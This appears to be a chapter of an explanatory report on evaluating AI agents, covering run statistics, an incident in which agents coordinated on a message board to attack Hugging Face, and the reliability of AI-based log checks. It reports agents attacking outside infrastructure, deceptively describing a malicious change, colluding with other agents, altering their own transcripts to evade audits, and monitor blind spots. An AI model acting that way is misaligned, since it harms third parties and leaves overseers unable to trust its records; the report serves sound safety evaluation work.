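The rate also varied widely between models. Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, 20 runs would all look clean about 1% of the time for Mythos 5 and 56% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models' 44 runs were all clean. If each model had about nine runs, the upper limit on its rate would be 28%, so these results are only weak evidence that the five models are safer.

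The calculation also assumes that one run doesn't affect another. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the 10 runs were not independent. At OpenAI the dependence was much stronger. Of the 533 agents that were on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack.

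Suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 starts a message board and that every other agent in its batch then joins. In a batch of 100, the chance that an agent starts a board is about 9.5%, so on average 9.5% of agents misbehave, yet about 90% of batches are clean. If agents misbehaved independently at the same average rate, 100 clean runs in a row would be almost impossible. When agents can influence one another, a clean batch of 100 is therefore closer to one observation than to 100. Testing agents one at a time would also miss most of the problem, since it would catch only the rare agent that starts a board.

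Finally, the runs have to be representative of how people will use the system. AISI's conditions were unusually permissive. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym as they were under the simpler research set-up. A similar reduction would lower the rate for AISI's agents from 8.2% to about 0.08%, and all 122 runs would then look clean 90% of the time. That would be an improvement, but 122 runs would be too few to measure the remaining rate.

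A test can also be too easy to reveal this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A developer who removed the unsolved tasks and set a short time limit would have a fairer test of skill, but would probably see much less of this behaviour.

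### How far to trust automatic log checks

These calculations also assume that checks catch every harmful run. If they catch only half, the upper limit after 122 clean results doubles to about 5%. People can rarely read everything, so most such checks rely on other AI models.

One such model helped Hugging Face detect the attack, and others helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. But judging what an agent was trying to do is harder than finding signs of an intruder, and Wijk and colleagues had trouble with it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers didn't notice some of the errors for a while and expect that others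 remain.

The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent in the attack proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, the summary didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them deliberately, though they saw no specific sign of this.

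The result of an automatic count can depend heavily on the definition used. In one count, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier counts with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

Some agents altered their transcripts. A sweep found false entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations the researchers saw were small, obvious trials, but the sweep missed others, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. More careful alterations would be harder to find, so auditors need some records that the agents can't reach, such as logs kept by the victim.

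Choosing which transcripts to read can also introduce error. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known steps of the attack. Such a search tends to miss runs that did something different. OpenAI later gave them 1,196, found by searching for any contact with the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check if they have two sets of records that should match.

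Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The agreed scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's own response.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested automatic labels in a setting where they knew the right answers. Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. One label recorded that an agent had checked the calculator only if the agent repeated the same calculation. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3 and the agent corrected the error by continuing with 6, but the label showed no check. In three of 30 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was checking but never repeated a calculation.

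Adeniji and colleagues compared the labels with human reviewers' judgements. The label about checking was the least reliable, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the task was far simpler than a hacking test. The researchers recommend that every automatic label come with the evidence for it and a note of whether the question applied to that run.

OpenAI has tried an automatic reviewer on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The reviewer is a second model that examines risky actions before an agent carries them out, and OpenAI already offers it to customers. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Blocking even one essential step might have stopped a run. But transcripts of a known attack can't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary work.

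False alarms matter more when harmful runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged runs would be harmful, and a person would have to read about 109 transcripts to find them.
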